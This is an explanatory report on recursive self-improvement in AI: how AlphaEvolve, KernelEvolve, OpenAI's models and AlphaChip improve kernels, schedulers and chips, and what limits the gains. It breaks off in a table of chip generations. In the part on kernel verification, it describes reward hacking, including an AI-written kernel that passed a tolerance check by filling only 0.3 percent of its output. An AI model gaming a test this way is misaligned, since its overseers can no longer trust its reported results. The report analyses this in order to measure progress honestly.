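# Recursive self-improvement of AI systems: which targets it can usefully act on and what limits it

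## What recursive self-improvement means and what it can change

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved system is then better at making the next improvement. The idea is almost as old as AI research, but for most of that time nobody could try it. Now people can, at least in part. The *Technical primer* of November 2026 from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how AI companies use agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, to write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

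These systems work on different things, such as the layout of a chip, a small program that a data centre runs all day, or the text used to train the next model. How much an improvement is worth and whether another can follow it depend a good deal on which of these the system changes.

### How a large model is built and run

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The prediction depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that store what the model learned in training. Training begins with weights that are more or less random. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Understanding AI*, a web explainer, compares this process to a big loop that adjusts the weights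 a little on every pass. In later stages, the model may train on examples of tasks with good answers, or it may attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and training then reinforces the text that led to correct answers. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the company runs the model for its users.

Training and running a model both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, carried out on thousands of specialised chips at once. A kernel is a small program that performs one such operation on a chip, and a scheduler decides which job runs on which machine and when. The model itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, engineers put a harness around it, a program that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working procedure. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a model as an agent when it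 runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

That gives five targets for improvement.

| Target | Example of a change | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A circuit layout that needs less power | Infrastructure |
| Systems software (kernels and schedulers) | A faster matrix multiplication, or fewer idle machines | Infrastructure |
| Agent harness | A better search tool, or an instruction to run the tests before finishing | Infrastructure |
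| Training recipe (architecture, method and data) | A different arrangement of the network, or cleaner text | Model |
| Weights | A further round of training, or a direct edit to the numbers | Model |

The infrastructure level is everything that can change without changing what the model has learned. For example, a faster kernel lets the same weights produce the same answers sooner. The model level is everything that determines what the model learns, plus the resulting weights.

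The line between infrastructure and the model is clear for chips but less clear for kernels and architectures. A kernel that rounds numbers more coarsely runs faster but also slightly changes the model's answers. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" architecture, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. *Understanding AI* gives the example of a model with a trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them per token. Although much of the appeal of this architecture is speed, choosing it is a model-level decision because engineers have to train the model that way.

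The harness is the hardest case. An agent that writes notes after each task and consults them before the next has learned in the ordinary sense, even though its weights haven't changed. Test-time training does change the weights while the model is in use, but Chen and colleagues group it with changes to the harness because both happen during deployment. Models can also be trained to use the harness. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another survey, describes a family of methods that train models to use tools and manage memory, so a new tool may help one model a lot and another only a little.

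Finally, a gain on one level can make a gain on the other possible. Faster kernels don't directly improve a model's abilities, but they free up compute, so a company can train a larger model on the same chips.

### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that RSI has begun, or that it never will, may have any of these claims in mind:

1. AI assists AI research.
2. An AI system makes an improvement to itself and keeps it.
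3. The improved system is better at making improvements.
4. Progress accelerates although outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay fixed.

AI can assist AI research without improving itself. In a hypothetical example, a company has an agent write faster kernels. The agent finds one that makes a model run 20 percent faster, and an engineer installs it on machines that serve a model other than the agent's. The agent has assisted AI research but has not itself changed. When the engineer later installs the same kernel on the machines that run the agent, the agent also works 20 percent faster, and it keeps that improvement.

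Whether the faster system is also better at improving itself depends on what limited the old version. If the old version spent most of its time writing candidate kernels, the new one will write more of them in the same time. If it spent most of its time waiting for a free chip to benchmark them on, the extra speed doesn't help, and the process ends after one round.

In the lucky case, the agent finds a further 10 percent in February, where the January version would have found 9, and 5 percent in March, where the February version would have found 4. Each version is better at making improvements than the one before it, which is all that RSI requires. But the easy savings are gone, and if the monthly gain keeps halving, the agent will never run more than about 1.46 times as fast as it did at the start. For progress to accelerate with the same engineers and chips, the monthly gains would have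 to grow, say from 20 percent to 22 and then 25. Even a steady 20 percent a month, which is fast exponential growth, would not count as acceleration, because the growth rate stays the same.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this stricter test. It uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" when the growth rate rises as the technology improves, with outside inputs held fixed. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

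The example also raises the question of what the "self" is, which Salvaggio (2026) asks about the whole debate in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Here, the self is the agent together with the machines it runs on. When a company's current model helps build the next one, the line of models, or the company, improves, but the current model does not change.

Authors use the term for different claims on the list. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research, which may involve only assistance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires the system to use its improved version to make further improvements. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has classified public uses of the term. In its classification, Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and others count any feedback from a model's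 capabilities to later models, while Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

Another use of the term fits none of the four. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve RSI for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they add that "we are not there yet". This definition specifies who does the work, but not how fast it goes. Clark seems to have noticed the difference. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a newsletter from the same month, in which Clark distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI companies.

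Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. If a company replaced every researcher with an agent that did equally good work at equal cost, its research would be fully automated but would continue at the same pace. If another company kept all its researchers, its research could still accelerate, since self-sustaining acceleration only requires that the amount of human labour not grow.

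Automation is also not sufficient for a laboratory to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues name two possible obstacles. New ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the agents may have to wait for something they cannot produce by thinking, such as data or the computing power for experiments.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Cunningham quotes, describe a serious counterargument. Even on a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could find more efficient algorithms, which would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find further efficiencies. Full automation would also remove the limit set by the supply of human researchers, which no amount of computing power can raise. So automation may well contribute to acceleration. Whether it is enough depends on how strong the feedback is compared with the growing difficulty of the work. This comparison can be stated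 exactly as the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

### From proof to testing

The first well-known statement of the idea, I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), already moves from automated design to an explosion. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This conclusion holds only if further improvements do not become too hard too quickly, a premise Good did not supply. The philosopher David Chalmers came close to stating it in 2010 with his proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

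Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), writing from about 2001 about a "seed AI", a system built to understand and modify itself. Yudkowsky expected true RSI only after such a system had reached considerable general intelligence. Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the economics of the intelligence explosion treated this as a question about returns, asking how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

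Neither author specified a mechanism, but Schmidhuber (2003) did in *Gödel Machines*. The paper describes a theoretical machine that must prove a rewrite of its code is worthwhile before making it. The machine starts with one program that interacts with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. It has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove that switching to one of them now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of continuing to search for something better, so a rewrite that passes is the best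 available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore even a useful rewrite of its own code if it cannot prove that the rewrite is useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements will always be unprovable, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that a realistic machine also cannot benefit from rewrites whose proofs require more time or memory than it has.

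With language models, it is hard to prove that even a simple change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. The tool should help, but whether it does depends on the model's training and the agent's tasks, and in some setups it can confuse the agent. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer, so the practical approach is to add the tool and see whether the agent improves.

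The system begins with a single coding agent, a language model with frozen weights in a harness with two tools. In each round, a selection program picks an agent from an archive, favoring high scorers with few descendants. This agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive even with a mediocre score, because such agents sometimes lead to good ones later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems, up from 20 percent for the first agent.

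In a control run, the original agent wrote all the modifications, and the results were worse. The improved agents therefore seem to have become better at making improvements, not just better at coding tasks. Still, the selection rule, the archive and the benchmark stayed as people had designed them. Zhang and colleagues also state that their design depends on the assumption that a higher score on coding tasks means a greater ability to modify oneself. This is plausible for an agent that is itself made of code, but would be much less plausible for one that, for example, plans training runs.

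Practically all current work on recursive self-improvement (RSI) uses some version of a loop that proposes a change, tests it and keeps it if it helps. Liu and colleagues call whatever carries out this loop the improver, and write one turn as *X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *F*ₖ), where *X* is the thing being improved, *I* the improver, *F* the feedback and *k* the version number. The process is recursive only if *I* improves too. If *I* stays the same on every turn, it is ordinary optimisation, however long it runs and however good *X* becomes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply a similar standard in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form of RSI, in which the system's ability to improve itself also improves.

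A self-improvement loop works by testing changes, so it depends on the verifier that decides whether a change is better, such as a timer, a test suite, a benchmark or another model. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement is strongest where the verifier is strongest, with formal proof checkers at the strong end and a model's opinion of its own work at the weak end. Language models that review their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail to correct it and sometimes make it worse. A weak verifier also makes reward hacking more likely, where the score rises without the achievement it was meant to measure. Some things have no good verifier. Salvaggio points out that code is easy to check, and that progress on checkable tasks may not extend to the other abilities a system would need to keep improving itself.

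This gives some reason to look first at the infrastructure around the model. Engineers can time a new kernel in seconds and undo a bad change to a harness with one command, while a new training recipe may need a long and expensive run before they can tell whether it works. Zhang and colleagues left training out of their experiment for a similar reason. But a target that is easy to improve may also soon have little room left for improvement. The question is therefore whether infrastructure is the more tractable target for self-improvement, and what would make the loop speed up or stall at either level.

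## AlphaEvolve and the software of Google's data centres

Google's data centres run some programs so often that speeding one up by a few percent saves a great deal of computing power. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes an agent that looks for such savings. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, built it around Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for more changes.

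### The search, step by step

An engineer has to give AlphaEvolve a working program and an evaluator. The program can be crude, but it needs markers around the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The evaluator is a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. For the job scheduler in Google's data centres, the starting program was the rule then in production, and the evaluator was a simulator that used records of past workloads.

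AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs that serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions for proposing changes, and any background the engineer has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the current code and gives the text that should replace it.
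4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program. It can start with small, easy tests, so that bad programs never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores if it looks promising.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two models, a fast one that produced many ideas and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones. A search needs thousands of proposals, and testing a single program can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.

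Like the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the database keeps a variety of programs, not only those with the highest scores. It maintains separate populations, called islands, and keeps good programs of different kinds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that distinguish these kinds.

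### The results and their baselines

| Target | Baseline | Gain on the target | Gain for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | The rule in production | Better placement of jobs | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | Rules written by experts | 23% faster on average | 1% less training time |
| Attention kernel | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster, and 15% for the code around it | No figure |
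| Product of two 4×4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications | No figure |

A careless scheduler wastes capacity. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, and those processors are then stranded. AlphaEvolve's rule scores every machine that has room for the job:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would take equal shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 8 processors and only 16 gigabytes free scores −4, and is the worse choice because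 the job would leave it with 4 free processors and no free memory.

Google's engineers tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across the company, where measurements matched the simulator's results. The rule had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve. A bad rule could have wasted capacity but not made a job fail, because the scheduler only ranks machines that can run the job.

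The second target was a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It cuts a large multiplication into blocks, or tiles. Blocks of the wrong size leave the chip idle while data loads, and the best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the size. The engineers collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel, used half of them in the search, and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. The search took days, while engineers had previously needed months.

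Language models use attention to relate each token to the others. For this operation, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code, which people don't normally edit by hand. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

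AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either worked only in special number systems or could not be applied recursively, by treating the blocks of a larger matrix as if they were numbers. AlphaEvolve's method can be applied recursively, and for two matrices of 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of recursion would save about 10 percent of the multiplications compared with Strassen's method. AlphaEvolve reached this method by improving a standard optimisation program, over 15 successive changes, until the program could find it. Google's faster training kernel does not use the method. In that kernel, AlphaEvolve changed only the size of the blocks, not how they are multiplied.

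### Amdahl's law

The kernel became 23 percent faster, but training time fell by only 1 percent, which implies that the kernel had taken up roughly 5 percent of training time.

Let *s* be the kernel's share of the total time and *σ* the factor by which it becomes faster. Its part of the time shrinks from *s* to *s*/*σ* and everything else stays the same, so the saving is

saving = *s* (1 − 1/*σ*)

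With *σ* = 1.23, the expression in brackets is 0.187. For the saving to be 0.01, *s* has to be about 0.053, or 5.3 percent. If "23 percent faster" instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23 percent, *s* is 0.01/0.23, or 4.3 percent. So the kernel took roughly 4 to 5 percent of Gemini's training time. (This is an estimate from rounded figures. If the true saving was anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, the share could be anywhere between 2 and 8 percent.)

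If AlphaEvolve had made the kernel infinitely fast, 1/*σ* would be zero and the saving would be *s*, still only 4 to 5 percent. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took, a limit known as Amdahl's law after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. A second 23 percent improvement would save less than the first, about 0.8 percent of the original training time, because the faster kernel now takes a smaller share.

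The obvious response is to target kernels that take up more of the running time. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that measures how long each kernel in a model takes and concentrates on those that take the longest. If a kernel accounts for 60 percent of the running time, a 1.5-fold speedup makes the whole model 25 percent faster. The same speedup to the Gemini kernel would make training less than 2 percent faster.

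But human experts have also worked longest on the biggest kernels. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured how much time each operation took in seven workloads. In language models, matrix multiplication and attention took most of the time. The researchers ran these with standard libraries, which they counted as already optimal. The remaining operations took between 9 and 17 percent of the time. Given how often AI-written kernels beat the existing ones, and by how much, the researchers expect a realistic saving of 1.3 to 2.5 percent.

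That estimate is probably too low for a company like Google, because AlphaEvolve made both matrix multiplication and attention faster, so calling them "already optimal" was too strong. Still, the only saving in total training time that Google has published is no larger than the estimate.

Some of the gain can also disappear when a kernel moves from a test into a real model. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents write kernels for parts of working models, then ran the models with those kernels. Speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on individual kernels produced a speedup of at most 1.25 times for a whole model. Amdahl's law accounts for part of this difference. The kernels also often failed in use, and only 20 percent of the winning sets ran correctly without repairs. Of the winning kernels for whole layers, 37 percent broke when combined with the same agent's kernels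 for the smaller operations within them.

### Larger gains at Meta and OpenAI

Meta reports much larger gains from a similar system. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes this agent, which writes kernels for the models that choose which advertisements people see. Language models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own, write candidate kernels, and a search program selects which ones to develop further. Each kernel's score is the standard version's running time divided by its own, or zero if its output is wrong. The agent also consults stored hardware manuals and past solutions, which it needs for Meta's own chips because no public model has been trained on code written for them.

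Meta (2026) reports that KernelEvolve enabled an advertising model on Nvidia chips to handle over 60 percent more requests than an already highly optimised version. On Meta's own chips, it made another advertising model train more than 25 percent faster. KernelEvolve also completes in hours work that used to take experts weeks.

Amdahl's law explains how KernelEvolve's gain can be so much larger than Google's. Handling 60 percent more requests means spending 37.5 percent less time on each, so the kernels that KernelEvolve replaced must have taken at least 37.5 percent of the time. In a language model, saving that much time would require faster matrix multiplication. Advertising models also use hundreds of unusual operations, such as looking up entries in huge tables, and no chip maker supplies well-tuned kernels for these. Agarwal and colleagues found that operations outside the well-tuned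 libraries took 58 percent of the running time on a model of this type.

KernelEvolve does less well on operations that experts have already optimized. Some basic operations hardly improved in 50 steps of search. For convolution, which slides a small filter along the data, its kernel ran up to 1.6 times as fast as the best standard version on the shapes Meta uses, but only half as fast on one much larger shape.

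AlphaEvolve's customers may also have benefited from having less heavily tuned code. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest systems after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. InfoQ (2026) points out that the announcement's figures all come from Google or its customers, without independent benchmarks.

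OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with the low estimate for language models. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that serve GPT-5.6 to users. Together with the model's other kernel improvements, this cut the total cost of serving by 20 percent, about ten times the saving that Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest. One likely reason is that Sol, besides replacing individual kernels, analysed the whole computation that produces a token and found work that the system could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. Agarwal and colleagues didn't count savings of that kind. But OpenAI doesn't describe the baseline in any detail, so it's hard to tell how inefficient the old code was.

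Sol also improved a small model that helps it generate text faster. A large model normally needs one full pass through its network for every token. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so each correct prediction saves a pass. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the size and structure of its draft model, started and supervised the training, and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. OpenAI says this made token generation over 15 percent more efficient.

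This last case falls between changing infrastructure and changing the model, because Sol changed the training recipe and weights of a neural network but not its own weights. The large model still checks every token, so a poor draft model slows generation without reducing quality. Training a draft model is therefore an unusually safe experiment to give to an AI system.

### Fast tests and their loopholes

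AI systems are well suited to improving this kind of software because most of their proposals can fail without doing much harm. A language model may propose hundreds of useless kernels, but timing them is a quick and easy way to find the good one. Even a long search is worthwhile when the resulting code will run billions of times. Engineers can also limit the damage from bad proposals, as Google's did when they let AlphaEvolve choose the size of the blocks but not alter the multiplication.

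New chips also keep creating work. The KernelEvolve Team writes that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes existing optimisations obsolete, and that an expert needs two to eight weeks to tune a kernel for each platform. An AI system can therefore stay useful for years, but much of this work restores an advantage that engineers already had on the previous chip, so the gains don't simply add up.

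A timer measures a kernel's speed exactly, but its correctness is harder to test. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing problems, accepts a kernel if its output differs from the correct output by less than a fixed tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues found that on 4 of the 60 problems they examined, the correct numbers are so small that an output of all zeros passes. One AI-written kernel scored a 283-fold speedup after filling in only 0.3 percent of its output, although the model that wrote it had not been trained to exploit the test. A system that searches through thousands of kernels for the highest score would be more likely to find and keep kernels that exploit such loopholes.

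The headline figures depend even more on the choice of baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests and let PyTorch, the standard software the kernels are compared with, use a faster number format supported by the chip. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower on average than PyTorch's. None of the seven leading models tested produced kernels that were faster than PyTorch's on average.

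These results are a reason to be cautious about KernelEvolve's perfect score on KernelBench. In *Import AI 439*, Clark compares it with the best model's 4 percent on the hardest tasks when the benchmark appeared in February 2025. The progress is real, but KernelEvolve checks outputs with the same tolerance-based function that accepted the zeros. Its results in production are better evidence, since Meta would not keep using advertising models that returned zeros for long. OpenAI has built a separate tool, FpSan, to help check the kernels that Sol writes.

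### Whether the systems became better at improving themselves

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and made Gemini's training faster, so it did improve something it depends on. But AlphaEvolve benefits only through the next version of Gemini, and the speedup is small. It would shorten a 100-day training run by one day. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes months.

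A better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better. When Novikov and colleagues ran the matrix search with only a small language model, the results were worse. But a new Gemini is better mainly because of other research, and AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving in training time can explain very little of the improvement.

Gemini can suggest instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these alongside the programs, in a separate database. The matrix search did worse without this feature. This small recursive element can make AlphaEvolve somewhat better at searching, but the language models, the evaluator and the selection method stay the same.

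*AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review Google DeepMind published a year after the announcement, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, where people had needed months. It also cut by 20 percent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes, and helped reduce the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 percent. The review reports no further reduction in Gemini's training time. Google may not have published one, but there is no public evidence that the first saving led to a larger second one.

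GPT-5.6 Sol has a shorter loop, because Sol itself runs on the kernels it rewrote. If serving costs 20 percent less, the same budget buys 25 percent more tokens, including tokens that Sol can use to improve the next kernel. As with any faster agent, the benefit depends on whether speed was the limit. OpenAI says it is optimistic that optimisation will accelerate, but it has not reported how much faster or better the improved Sol was at finding its next improvement.

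KernelEvolve gains little from its own kernels, since most of them run advertising models and not the language models that write the code. But it may be learning from practice. After solving a problem, it adds the successful strategy to its store of knowledge, which Meta says lets it solve similar problems in fewer search steps. Meta also uses records of past searches to train smaller models that specialise in kernels. If it does need fewer steps, KernelEvolve comes closest of the three systems to an improver that itself improves. Checking this would require counting the search steps for comparable kernels over time while keeping the same language model, and Meta's account gives no such count.

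## Chips designed with AI

A faster kernel brings a chip closer to its peak speed, but it cannot raise the peak. If a kernel already uses 70 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity, running the same arithmetic more efficiently can make it at most 1.43 times as fast. A better chip raises the peak. AI systems now help design chips, but a factory still has to make them. A company waits a year or more for a new chip, while it can install a new kernel within hours of finding it.

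### From circuit code to data centre

Engineers start designing a chip by writing code that describes what each circuit computes, in a language such as SystemVerilog. Software translates this description into standard cells, the small ready-made parts that make up a chip. Other programs place these cells and some larger blocks on the silicon and connect them with wires that must be short enough for signals to arrive on time. Engineers also have to verify that the circuits do what the specification requires, because a mistake in silicon is very expensive to fix. They then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

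AI tools exist for each of these steps. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI in chip design, cites VerilogCoder for writing circuit code, MaskPlace for placement and Saarthi for verification. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a Futurum Group analyst's report on the company's first chip, that engineers start hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the design software's logs, look for the cause of a failure, change some settings and try again, while people still direct the project.

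After tape-out, most of the work is physical. The factory prints the circuits on silicon wafers, and a packaging line joins each chip to its memory. Engineers test the first samples, raise the share of chips that work, and install them in data centres that need power and cooling. AI can help with some of this, for example by finding faults in the samples, but it doesn't replace the factory or the power supply.

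### AlphaChip and the dispute over its comparisons

Google's AlphaChip, introduced in 2020, uses a neural network to place the large blocks of a chip one at a time. The finished layout is scored on estimates such as total wire length, and over many attempts the network learns to choose placements that lead to good scores. It can also be trained on earlier chips before it starts on a new one.

According to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Google used AlphaChip to help lay out four generations of its AI chips, the TPUs, which cut the time for this step from months to hours. Google called the layouts superhuman, but in 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested the code that Google had released and reported that older methods and a commercial tool often did as well or better.

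Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reply in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics never ran the method as Google had described it. They say the critics did not first train it on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many programs to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested it on designs that did not resemble modern chips.

The missing practice is the most serious of these objections, because learning from earlier chips is much of the reason to use a neural network here. If the critics left it out, their result is weak evidence of how well AlphaChip can perform. But the objection doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best commercial tools. That would require running both at full strength on the same modern designs, and Google keeps its TPU designs private. Goldie and colleagues also point out that Google and outside chipmakers have used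 the method. This is good evidence that the layouts work in production, but it doesn't measure how much better they are.

AlphaChip has a small recursive element, since each chip gives it more to train on. But the layout step now takes only hours, so making it faster still would hardly shorten a design project that lasts more than a year.

### Rewriting the circuits

AlphaEvolve, the Gemini-based search system that sped up Google's kernels, worked at an earlier step, on the circuit code itself. Google's engineers had already heavily optimised an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from it, and the TPU's designers confirmed that the new version was correct. Novikov and colleagues report that the standard design software independently made the same saving at a later step. The edit showed that a language model can improve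 expert circuit code, but it probably made little difference to the finished chip.

OpenAI reports larger changes. Its first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference, which means running trained models. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes circuits that OpenAI's models improved in this chip and in work with the chipmaker AMD. The models rewrite the circuit code, and commercial tools from Synopsys then check that the new circuit behaves like the old one and estimate its power, performance and area. The approach works in large part because these tools are a strong verifier.

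According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together shrank the standard cells of the chip's vector unit by about 13 percent and those of its matrix unit by about 10 percent. Tests of the silicon confirmed the changes.

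If a chip's arithmetic units shrink by 10 percent, about 11 percent more of them fit in the same space, but that doesn't mean the chip will generate 11 percent more text per second. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) explains that token-by-token text generation is usually limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Adding arithmetic units doesn't make the chip fetch data faster.

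The results with AMD have a harder baseline, since AMD has long designed graphics processors and had already heavily optimised these blocks. Webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026) reports improvements of up to 14 percent in power, performance and area on parts of AMD's flagship processor. OpenAI describes this as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture, which is better evidence than a benchmark score because a faulty circuit would cost AMD a lot. AMD verified single-digit percentage gains on its next flagship central processor.

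The 14 percent figure is the best result on a single block. As with kernels, the gain for the whole processor is smaller and depends on how many blocks the models can improve and how large those blocks are.

OpenAI also tested whether newer models design chips better. It had five models improve two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and design versions of them from a written specification. With the same budget of about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra at improving PicoRV32. Scores for new designs were higher still, but 凤凰网 notes, and OpenAI acknowledges, that a model starting from a specification can leave out features such as performance counters, which makes the processor look better than it would in a real product.

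So the models are getting better at designing chips, as RSI requires. But Jalapeño can't have contributed to this improvement, because it had not yet gone into service when OpenAI ran the tests.

### From a design to a working chip

Chips for more advanced manufacturing processes take longer to design. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* gives 12 to 24 months for older processes and 18 to 36 months for the most advanced ones. Sequoia has invested in a company that sells faster chip design, so it has some interest in making conventional chip design look slow, but Futurum Group also considers 18 to 24 months fast for an advanced AI chip. Jalapeño is in the advanced group, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

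OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. The nine months may leave out a lot of early work. In early 2025, TechSpot was already citing a Reuters report that a team of 40 would send a design to TSMC within months.

Even 16 months is fast, but it's hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between its own software and hardware engineers. Futurum Group says Broadcom, OpenAI's partner, had spent a decade developing the packaging that such chips need, partly through its work on Google's TPUs. It expects that losing any one of these advantages would move the schedule back towards the norm. The second generation will be a better test of AI's contribution, since a one-off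 advantage would not speed up development again.

The time after tape-out is easier to estimate. If the 16 months began in mid-2024, tape-out came in about October 2025. Samples were running in the laboratory by June 2026, and OpenAI plans the first deployment by the end of the year. First use would then come about 14 months after tape-out, longer than the nine months OpenAI gives for the design.

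Ricursive Intelligence wants to shorten the design stage much further, from years to weeks (Peddie, *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*). Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who created AlphaChip at Google, launched the company in 2025 to build AI that designs better chips, which are then used to train better AI. Investors put in $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026, less than two months after the company's public launch, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal. The company had fewer than ten employees at the time. The investors were betting mostly on the founders' record, and the valuation is not evidence that the method works.

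### How many generations fit into five years

The table gives the number of chips that reach first use within 60 months if only the design becomes faster and the time from tape-out to first use stays at 14 months. In the third column, each design starts only when the previous chip is in use. In the last column, a team starts the next design immediately after each tape-out.

| Design time | Start of design to first use | Chips in five years, one after another | Chips in five years, overlapping |
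|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 50 months | 1 | 1 |
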